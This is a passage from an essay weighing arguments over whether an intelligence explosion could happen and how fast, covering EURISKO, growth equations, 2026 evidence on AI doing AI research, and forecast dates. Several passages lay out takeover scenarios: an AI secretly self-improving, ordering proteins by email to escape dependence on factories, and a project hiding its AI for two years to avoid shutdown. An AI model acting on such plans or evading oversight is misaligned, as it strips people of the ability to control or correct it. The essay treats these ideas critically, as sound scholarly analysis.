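### Seed AI and the case of EURISKO

Chalmers mentions that the process could in principle start below human level, with a machine worse than people at most things but good enough at improving itself. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a plan for such a machine. Muehlhauser's chapter *Intelligence Explosion* describes how a seed AI would work, mostly in a passage from Yudkowsky.

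At first the AI is a "baby". Left to improve itself, it would stop almost immediately, so its programmers improve it through ordinary engineering. Eventually the AI can make some of the improvements itself. A few of these are large enough to lead to others, which lead to more, and the AI surpasses its programmers.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected Yudkowsky's terms for repeated self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). A "cascade" is one development leading to another. A "cycle" is a cascade that can repeat because its last improvement helps with its first. An "insight" is new information that greatly increases the ability to find further improvements. A seed AI needs cycles because a cascade that doesn't repeat will end when its opportunities run out.

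Yudkowsky's example of a machine that fell short is EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find promising ideas in areas as different as mathematics and the design of fleets for a space-war game. Some of its heuristics could propose and change heuristics, including themselves. For example, it used a rule to investigate extreme cases to derive one to investigate cases close to the extremes. Lenat worked hard to find a way to write the rules so that a change would often produce a different useful rule rather than a broken one.

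EURISKO improved some of its rules for making rules. The improved rules made a few more improvements, and then the process stopped. Yudkowsky attributes this to the program's limited intelligence. A human had supplied the intelligence in the original rules, and EURISKO had far too little of its own to continue once it had made the few improvements within its reach. He concludes that a program must pass a threshold to keep improving itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of December 2008, he argued that a process capable of significant progress on other processes should either flatline or explode when turned on itself, and that steady progress on a human scale was extremely unlikely.

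EURISKO is poor evidence for the threshold because it is an example only of the flatline. Lenat's own explanation, which another commenter on *Recursion, Magic* pointed out to Yudkowsky, was that the program lacked knowledge. This led him to spend the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers can use. If the program lacked knowledge rather than intelligence, a more intelligent version with the same knowledge might have stalled too. Even the program's successes are uncertain. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reported no known confirmation of Lenat's results, or even a serious attempt at one.

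Programs like this one led sceptics to doubt unlimited self-improvement in general. Yampolskiy reports that some call the hope of it the "bootstrap fallacy", and that others see a catch-22, since a machine would already have to be superhuman to start the process. A few failures by programs far below the human level don't establish either claim, but they do leave Yudkowsky's threshold without an observed example, at least among machines.

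Muehlhauser points out that chimpanzees and people share 99 percent of their coding DNA, so an observer might have expected the human brain to be only a moderate improvement on the chimpanzee's. But people went on to invent farming, writing, science and industry, each of which helped make the next possible. This suggests that a modest change in a brain can have enormous consequences. However, people achieved all of this with roughly the same brains, by accumulating knowledge and passing it on, whereas a seed AI is supposed to redesign itself.

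### Rewriting its own code or designing a successor

These authors describe two different processes as self-improvement. In one, a program rewrites its own code, as EURISKO did. In the other, an AI system designs a new one, which is what Good had in mind. Barrat treats these as two versions of the same idea in the excerpt from his book that Gizmodo published. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* defended treating them this way, arguing that if an AI can write a better AI, it does not matter whether it calls the new code "self".

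Good's conclusion holds for either process, since both would produce a more intelligent machine, but the two can fail for different reasons. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run and makes them faster. Applied to its own code, a compiler might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would gain nothing. Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive self-improvement, because the compiler's method of finding improvements stays the same. A machine would not qualify by buying more memory either, though it might by inventing a faster kind.

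The preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in recent AI and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. Language models that criticize and revise their own answers typically stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their revisions can make the answers worse. A program called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but it keeps or discards changes based on its scores on tests that people designed.

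Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system would need a nearly complete description of itself to keep improving itself recursively without outside help, much as von Neumann's self-reproducing machines carried their own blueprints. This may be true of a system that rewrites itself, but designing a successor does not seem to require such a description. People have designed programs that play chess far better than they can, while understanding very little of how their own brains work.

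An AI can also work on a successor without interpreting the billions of numbers inside a neural network. It can write training software, choose data and run experiments, as human researchers do. But training a large model is slower and more expensive than editing a program. Because the successor is a separate system, the AI also has more reason to worry that their goals will differ. Yudkowsky tried to solve this problem in *Creating Friendly AI*.

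Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct self-improvement, in which one system makes all the changes, from indirect self-improvement, in which people or several AI systems make them together. Programmers who use AI to build better AI are doing a limited version of the indirect kind. He hesitates to call it self-improvement because the people involved do not become more intelligent.

### Objections to the possibility of an explosion

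Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded Palm and later worked on theories of the brain, accepted that machines would become more intelligent than people but rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, he argued that a computer able to design faster computers would speed up progress for a while. But because computers can only be so big and so fast, we would reach the same limit slightly sooner. He added that intelligence depends on experience and training, which take time, as well as on algorithms.

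Yampolskiy agrees that physics sets an ultimate limit on computation, but says we are obviously far from running out of matter to build computers with. If he is right, "the same limit" could still be far above human intelligence. Hawkins's point about training is harder to answer. Copies of a trained machine don't need to be trained, but the first machine does, and a new design may have to start learning from scratch.

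The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the premise about extendible methods in a 2012 reply to Chalmers. People may be able to extend a method without being able to extend it very far, since the improvements may get smaller and approach a limit. Complexity theory gives one reason to expect this. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP. This would mean that some problems have no fast general method of finding an answer, even though an answer is easy to check. If so, Yampolskiy notes, people and machines will only ever solve some kinds of problem approximately, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

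Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, replied that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that can improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, not one that can improve without limit. This is a good answer to the point about complexity, because people cannot solve those problems quickly either, but a weaker answer to McDermott's more general point. An explosion is possible if the limit lies far above the human level, but there must still be some reason to believe that a particular method will get there, and many AI methods have worked well at first and then stalled.

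In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the proportionality thesis. He says that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that the evidence from research counts against it. Good ideas become harder to find, he argues, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

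The number of transistors on a chip did keep doubling, however, because companies kept hiring researchers. Defenders of the explosion can argue that if machines do AI research, each improvement makes the researchers better or more numerous, which might offset the growing difficulty. Whether it would depends on how quickly research capacity and difficulty each grow, which is the subject of the growth equations in the debate about takeoff speed. Thorstad's evidence counts heavily against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and it means that Chalmers cannot treat proportionality as the natural assumption, but it does not show that an explosion is impossible.

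Hanson bases his objection on the history of tools. In the opening chapters of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he points out that people have always used tools to improve other tools, sometimes in short loops that produce a burst of progress. These bursts usually run out, and he counts no more than three in history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. He asks what evidence would persuade an investor to back "UberTool", an imaginary company that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries.

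The closest real example Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson thinks the conditions were close to ideal, but the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

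Yudkowsky replied that the difference lies in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. Engelbart's software made his team's work easier but did not change their brains, whereas an AI would improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. This difference makes Engelbart a poor test of the theory, but it does not answer the point about small insights. If AI progress needs thousands of them, a single machine might have to do the work of a whole research community. Good's comparison of a machine with a single man leaves the same gap.

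### Whether machines now do AI research

When these books came out, no machine did AI research in any serious sense. In 2026 the leading AI companies say their systems do, and most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves.

According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has since become the bottleneck. Anthropic called this an instance of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. For example, if writing code took 40 percent of a project's time, a machine that did it instantly would make the project about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 percent of the work would remain.

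The share of code that a model writes therefore does not measure its share of research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

OpenAI advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. In September, in *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention.

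None of this is yet the process Good described. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (other reports give a lower figure) describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress might stall, which the company thinks unlikely. AI might keep making research more efficient while people decide the direction of that research, which is where Anthropic places itself now. Or AI might take over the whole process, and only this would be full recursive self-improvement.

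The best independent evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out tasks using a computer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had about six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

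The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The only problem they could not fix themselves was a bug in the software that ran them. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

Even so, the papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, inadequate tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer available to the agents rejected their drafts in every round, often identifying the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the work, and both finished with more than half of their budget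 for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

In Chalmers's terms, this looks like a correlation obstacle, because the agents' engineering ability had not come with research judgment. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Companies have since released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. We can infer little from their existing results about how long the weakness will last.

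Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. If most progress in AI comes from improving measurable quantities like these, machines could produce much of it even if they cannot write a good paper. If progress depends on deciding what to measure and when to abandon an idea, people still limit its pace. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' AI development is of each kind.

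## How fast the explosion would go

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, worked through a simple case. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines running on those computers take over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

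2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and at the end of it the computers are infinitely fast.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats this as a toy model and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model breaks down in the later steps. After ten doublings, the machines think 1,024 times as fast as they did at first and have 17 hours to complete the eleventh. They might design a new chip in that time, but somebody would still have to make it in a factory whose equipment runs no faster than before.

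Moravec improved the model in 1999 by asking how quickly the machines have to speed up. Suppose each generation of machines builds the next, and the first takes two years to do it. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the total time is

2 + 2/4 + 2/9 + 2/16 + … ≈ 3.3 years

so there is still a date at which the speed becomes infinite. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the series is 2 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4 + …, which grows without limit, and no such date exists. The machines therefore don't have to speed up exponentially for the model to blow up, but linear gains are too slow.

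Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a version of the series that starts at 18 months and adds up to 36. He did not trust the number, but he thought the reasoning exposed a mistake in one of Kurzweil's charts. The chart showed Moore's law continuing at its old pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil told him that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky replied in the paper that minds running a million times as fast as ours would get through the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to produce the next chip. This seems right about the design work, though experiments and manufacturing would not speed up nearly as much.

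### Effort, difficulty and reinvestment

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more general formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, was unlikely because early success would attract money and talent, and improvement might be easy for a while, for example if there were already plenty of computers for a new program to run on.

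The formula is nearly a definition, since the only way to measure recalcitrance is to divide the effort by the progress it produced. It is still useful, because anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to say whether effort will stay small or recalcitrance will rise as effort grows.

Yudkowsky had asked much the same question a year earlier, in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its intelligence to find better algorithms, faster hardware or more hardware, each of which may make it more intelligent. He wanted to know how much intelligence it would gain in return.

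He illustrated the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. The important number was k, the average number of neutrons each neutron eventually produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

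The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction needed those neutrons to grow at all. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had been enough for a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The same return can produce very different speeds, depending on how long each round of reinvestment takes.

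One of three possible outcomes Yudkowsky described for AI is an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns diminish so steeply that reinvestment is almost useless. In his example, an amount of work w produces an improvement of only log(w). If w is 1,000, the improvement is 6.908. Adding this to w and trying again raises the improvement to 6.915, and further rounds raise it even less.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AIs contribute a growing share of the world's research, and the world economy still grows exponentially, but at a higher rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", the returns are large and quick because the AI rewrites its software or rents more computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

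### One equation, three speeds

Some simple mathematics shows how much depends on the returns. Let I be intelligence, starting from 1, and let t be the time in years. Suppose the system now does all its own research, so that its optimization power equals I. If recalcitrance is I^(1−r), Bostrom's formula becomes

dI/dt = I^r

When r is 1, the system never gets harder to improve. When r is 0.5, a system at I = 100 needs ten times as much effort for the same gain as it did at the start. When r is 1.5, it needs only a tenth as much. The solutions are:

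| r | I after t years | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 10 months | 18 years | 198 years |
| 1 | e^t | 8 months | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1 / (1 − t/2)² | 7 months | 1.8 years | 1.98 years |

With r = 1.5, the curve has a vertical asymptote at two years, where I becomes infinite. With r = 1 growth is exponential, and with r = 0.5 it is slower. Neither of these curves has a vertical asymptote.

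The three systems take almost the same time to double. An observer with a rough measure of intelligence might be unable to tell from the first doubling which curve a system was on, even though one system takes 198 years to reach 10,000 and another takes less than two.

The equation also leaves out a constant. If dI/dt = k·I^r, where k is now just a rate, then r sets the shape of the curve and k sets its speed. A system with r = 1.5 and k = 0.01 has an asymptote but takes 180 years to reach 100, while one with r = 0.5 and k = 10 has no asymptote and gets there in 1.8 years. People who argue about whether r is above or below 1 are therefore arguing about whether the curve has an asymptote, and not necessarily about how fast its early part would go.

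Economists have a way of estimating r. Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, which Ord explains, is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential.

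Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be their computational efficiency, meaning how much useful work they get from a given amount of computing. If the total computing is C, the amount of research labour is L = C·A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. If computing stays constant, growth is faster than exponential exactly when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8, doubling the researchers makes research about 1.74 times as fast. With β = 0.5, r is 1.3 and there is an asymptote, but with β = 1.2, r is 0.6 and there is none.

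Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion by citing the finding that chip progress needs ever more researchers. This is evidence that β is large for chips, but it does not settle the matter, which depends on whether β is larger than λ for AI software.

Ord adds that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, all at about the level of a human researcher, rather than growth in intelligence, so he calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing would make present systems good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and improvement may level off on other tasks.

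### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the equation dI/dt = I^r, any growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of I. Take

dI/dt = I · log(I)

instead, and start at I = e, which is about 2.718. After one year I is about 15, after two it is about 1,600, and after three it is about 530 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, because the logarithm of I is itself growing exponentially, yet I is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, on the grounds that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. It could be realistic if, say, I is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others multiply. Ord admits that a small change to the exponents would push growth into one of the more familiar types.

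Ord's stronger argument is about how long each round of improvement takes. AI improves in discrete rounds, in which a company trains a model, the model helps with research, and the research goes into the next model. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least six months, at most eight fit into four years. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement over those four years is also finite, however enormous.

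An asymptote therefore requires the rounds to become shorter and shorter, approaching zero. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it makes. Ord proves that there is an asymptote if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

The proof has three cases. If the rounds take infinitely long in total, only finitely many can happen before any given date. If the improvements have a finite total, the system stays below some ceiling. If the total time is finite and the total improvement is infinite, the system completes infinitely many rounds in a finite time and passes every level. Solomonoff's machines fall under the third case, because their rounds last 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, which adds up to 4 years, and their speed doubles in each round.

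Exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. Ord imagines a system that multiplies its capability by 2^A in every round, with rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It has no asymptote, because the total time is infinite. Another system adds only 1/n to its capability in the nth round, but its rounds are slightly shorter, lasting 1/n^1.01. It reaches an asymptote after about a hundred times the length of its first round.

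Ord thinks the generation time will reach a minimum in practice. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes the model good at research, and the gains from rewriting them would soon run out.

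He suggests that an explosion might then go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a machine's pace, until it levels off near some limit. That limit could be well below the highest possible intelligence, for instance if the system runs out of the kind of data it needs to learn some skills.

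Even so, an intelligence explosion could be fast. Suppose each round of work improves a system by 50 percent and takes a year. If AI cut the round to a month and could cut it no further, the system would improve about 130-fold a year. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would leave the shape of the curve unchanged, would fit a decade of progress into each year. The asymptote is important for the mathematics, but its absence would make little difference to people living through a 130-fold annual improvement.

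### One project or the whole economy

The equations don't specify whether the thing that grows is a single AI, all the world's AI systems or the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about this. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. But in their book, Hanson puts the chance that a single hand-coded AI will suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and estimates that Yudkowsky puts it above 10 percent.

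In the scenario that Yudkowsky considered typical, an AI project at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government reaches the point where its AI can keep improving itself. The AI works mainly on its own code, because changes to code bring gains so quickly. He compares an investment that multiplies by 100 in a year with one that multiplies by 1.001 in an hour. If the gains can be reinvested immediately, the second multiplies by more than 6,000 in a year. Once the easy improvements run out, the AI is intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular machinery, and after that no longer depends on anybody's factories.

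One of the several steps in this scenario now looks weaker. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow program that did not improve itself, largely solved the prediction of protein structures. The task therefore needed much less than superintelligence, and the predictions have not enabled anyone to build molecular factories.

Yudkowsky was flexible about the exact speed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, he noted that a processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 steps one after another in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered this range narrow and thought it would be a coincidence if a takeoff fell at a pace people find comfortable. He added that his argument did not need a takeoff to last only a week and would still hold if it took two years. A commenter objected that if people noticed the AI after the first year,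 they would have a year to destroy it. The reply was that a project can keep a secret for two years. That is true, but the argument then depends on security as well as on the growth of intelligence.

Hanson reasoned from economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and now doubles about every 15 years. Farming thus sped up growth by a factor of about 280, and industry by about 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In 2008 Hanson himself estimated that it would fall to between a week and a month, and he expected the change to take a few years at most.

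Hanson expected a takeoff that was fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected this growth to happen across the whole economy, with many firms taking part.

Hanson argued that innovations leak to competitors, which limits the leader's advantage. Early life kept its advantage over lifeless chemistry, and people kept theirs over chimpanzees, because the losers couldn't copy the winners. Farmers could copy other farmers, and industrialists other industrialists, so their leads were much smaller. AI companies can hire each other's staff, buy from the same suppliers and study each other's products. Hanson said a lead would be bigger if success depends on a few crucial insights or if each win makes the next one easier, and smaller if firms share standards, own parts of one another, or need each other's products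 to do their work.

Hanson also thought that whole brain emulation was more likely than hand-coded AI to come first, and described how that might happen. In his scenario, investors stay away while an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs a trillion dollars. Once it costs less than a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail. When one group finally produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative, investors put much more money into the others, and the leader is at most about a year ahead. It then has to make the emulation cheaper to run, mostly through many small improvements. Some firm starts selling emulations as soon as they cost less than human workers, even though this helps its competitors learn how they work. The economy soon grows much faster, and some people become extraordinarily rich, but nobody takes over the world.

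Carl Shulman, a researcher who contributed guest posts to the debate, found the ending implausible. He argued that the first project could scan a few capable people who shared its aims and make millions of copies of them. The copies would start out wanting the same things, and the project could test their loyalty and use earlier backups to restore any that drifted. He thought a government that understood this would take over the firm before it sold anything. Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants." He argued that even twins fight, and that firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty.

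Shulman's point is stronger than that answer suggests. Hanson argues against a takeover on the grounds that competitors learn from each other and groups fall apart, but a group of copied minds with common aims would be less likely to fall apart. Shulman's argument, however, depends on the leader keeping its secret for long enough and having enough computers to run millions of copies at high speed. The strongest systems of 2026 are trained neural networks rather than emulations or hand-coded programs.

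The philosopher Magnus Vinding takes Hanson's side in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a book he first published in 2016. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who suggested in 2010 that companies such as Intel were already superintelligences that improved themselves. Intel's people and computers design faster chips, which make the next design easier. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got bigger. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing AI software, progress would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. To remove those bottlenecks, the agents would have to advance the whole economy, which everybody is already working on.

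Intel resembles Engelbart's team in that its engineers' brains stayed the same. Each round of its loop also takes years, which limits how often the gains can compound. So Intel is weak evidence about a system that could improve its own reasoning in weeks. Vinding's point about bottlenecks is better. He notes in another essay that many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency can double at most two or three times. An AI could become far more intelligent while much of the physical economy improved slowly. How far that would hold back the AI depends on how much it could achieve with existing computers.

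### The argument about evidence

Hanson and Yudkowsky came to see that they disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had tested for decades on other kinds of growth. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, and that the distant future is the worst place to try them out because nobody can check the results. Similarly, psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish a project more accurately if they ask how long similar projects took (the "outside view") than if they imagine the details.

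Yudkowsky answered with a point from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s policymakers relied on a curve that linked unemployment and inflation, but the link had held only while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed stopped, people changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Yudkowsky argued that past growth curves came from human brains that stayed the same, so a forecast for minds that can be faster, larger or better designed needs a theory of what produced those curves.

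Yudkowsky also complained that everybody who takes the outside view picks a different set of past events. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, and one online commenter compared it with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own approach, because theorists can disagree just as much about underlying causes.

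Yudkowsky's theory distinguished the process that does the improving from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies but hardly ever changed how natural selection works, and people invented agriculture and computers with the same kind of brain. In the rare cases where an improvement also improved the process itself, as with sex or writing, later improvements came faster. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself would have no part that stayed fixed, so its growth should break with all earlier trends.

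In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson tests this theory against history. He argues that if it were right, human culture should have increased growth much more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps seem to have been similar in size. The theory also implies that writing drove the farming revolution, he argues, but few farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Hanson grants that improvements to the process of improvement are probably stronger on average, but sees no sign that they matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks. Yudkowsky replies that Hanson is reading too much into his account, and admits that he didn't think of farming when he listed major innovations. I think Hanson has the better argument here, because a theory of what drives growth should address farming.

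Yudkowsky's best evidence was human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Selection seems to have kept producing more intelligence without needing exponentially more time for each step. He reached a similar conclusion from the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation makes the brain more efficient, selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy if extra thinking is of little use. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy.

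He then imagined a mind that applies this pressure to itself. If steady pressure from outside produced steady gains, pressure that grows with each gain should produce faster and faster gains.

The evolutionary record is evidence against progress fizzling out below the human level, but it is weaker evidence about what happens above that level. Yudkowsky mentioned several of the difficulties himself. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so the pressure for bigger brains seems to have eased. We also could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

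Chess shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. Exponential increases in computing power give a chess program only linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. These look like steeply diminishing returns partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out. Equal steps in rating multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by equal factors, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Better software also raised ratings. According to Yudkowsky, Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

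Hanson and Yudkowsky each conceded some points. Hanson saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern of past growth would not continue. In comments on a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, he said he had left better-designed minds out of his formal model of an emulation economy to keep it workable, and did not think their effect was negligible. Yudkowsky conceded that his theory made only vague, qualitative predictions and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he still thought that faster, larger and better-designed minds would all push growth well above Hanson's estimates.

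Yudkowsky's case that past trends would not hold seems stronger to me than his case that one project would pull far ahead. The first requires only that improving a mind brings large gains, while the second also requires those gains to come faster than competitors can copy the improvements. Evolution offers no evidence about whether they would.

### Measured acceleration

Researchers can now measure how quickly AI is improving, which nobody could do usefully in 2008. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold a year). METR later corrected the figures for recent models downwards by up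 to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the length of tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, or grows about 7-fold a year.

Progress by this measure has clearly sped up, but companies also spent far more on computing and found new training methods over the same years, so the speed-up is not yet evidence of an intelligence explosion. In an explosion, AI's own contribution to research would have to cause the speed-up and grow as the systems improve. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold speed-up in its progress, even though its model writes most of its code.

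Ord also cautions that a time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best systems have already reached that level.

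Even with a perfect measure of intelligence, a short stretch of data could make an asymptote more or less likely but couldn't establish one, because its existence depends on the whole future course of growth. Ord shows that a measure growing by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after could continue that pattern for ever without an asymptote, since the pattern fits a curve of roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Many people would conclude from the same figures that the measure was heading for one.

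He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If these times are still falling, progress could speed up a good deal even if the improvements from one model to the next don't get larger. If they have stopped falling, any further acceleration must come from larger improvements in each generation.

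## When it would happen, and how forecasters judged the dates

Someone could be certain that an intelligence explosion would take a week and still not know whether it would start in ten years or two hundred. Most of these authors gave a date anyway. The dates are hard to compare because they refer to different events, ranging from a cheap computer with the computing power of a human brain to a machine that outperforms every human at everything.

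| Author and year | Event forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 computer with the computing power of a brain | 2030 |
| Vinge, 1993 | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years |
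| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines that routinely pass the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | One year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence | 2045 |
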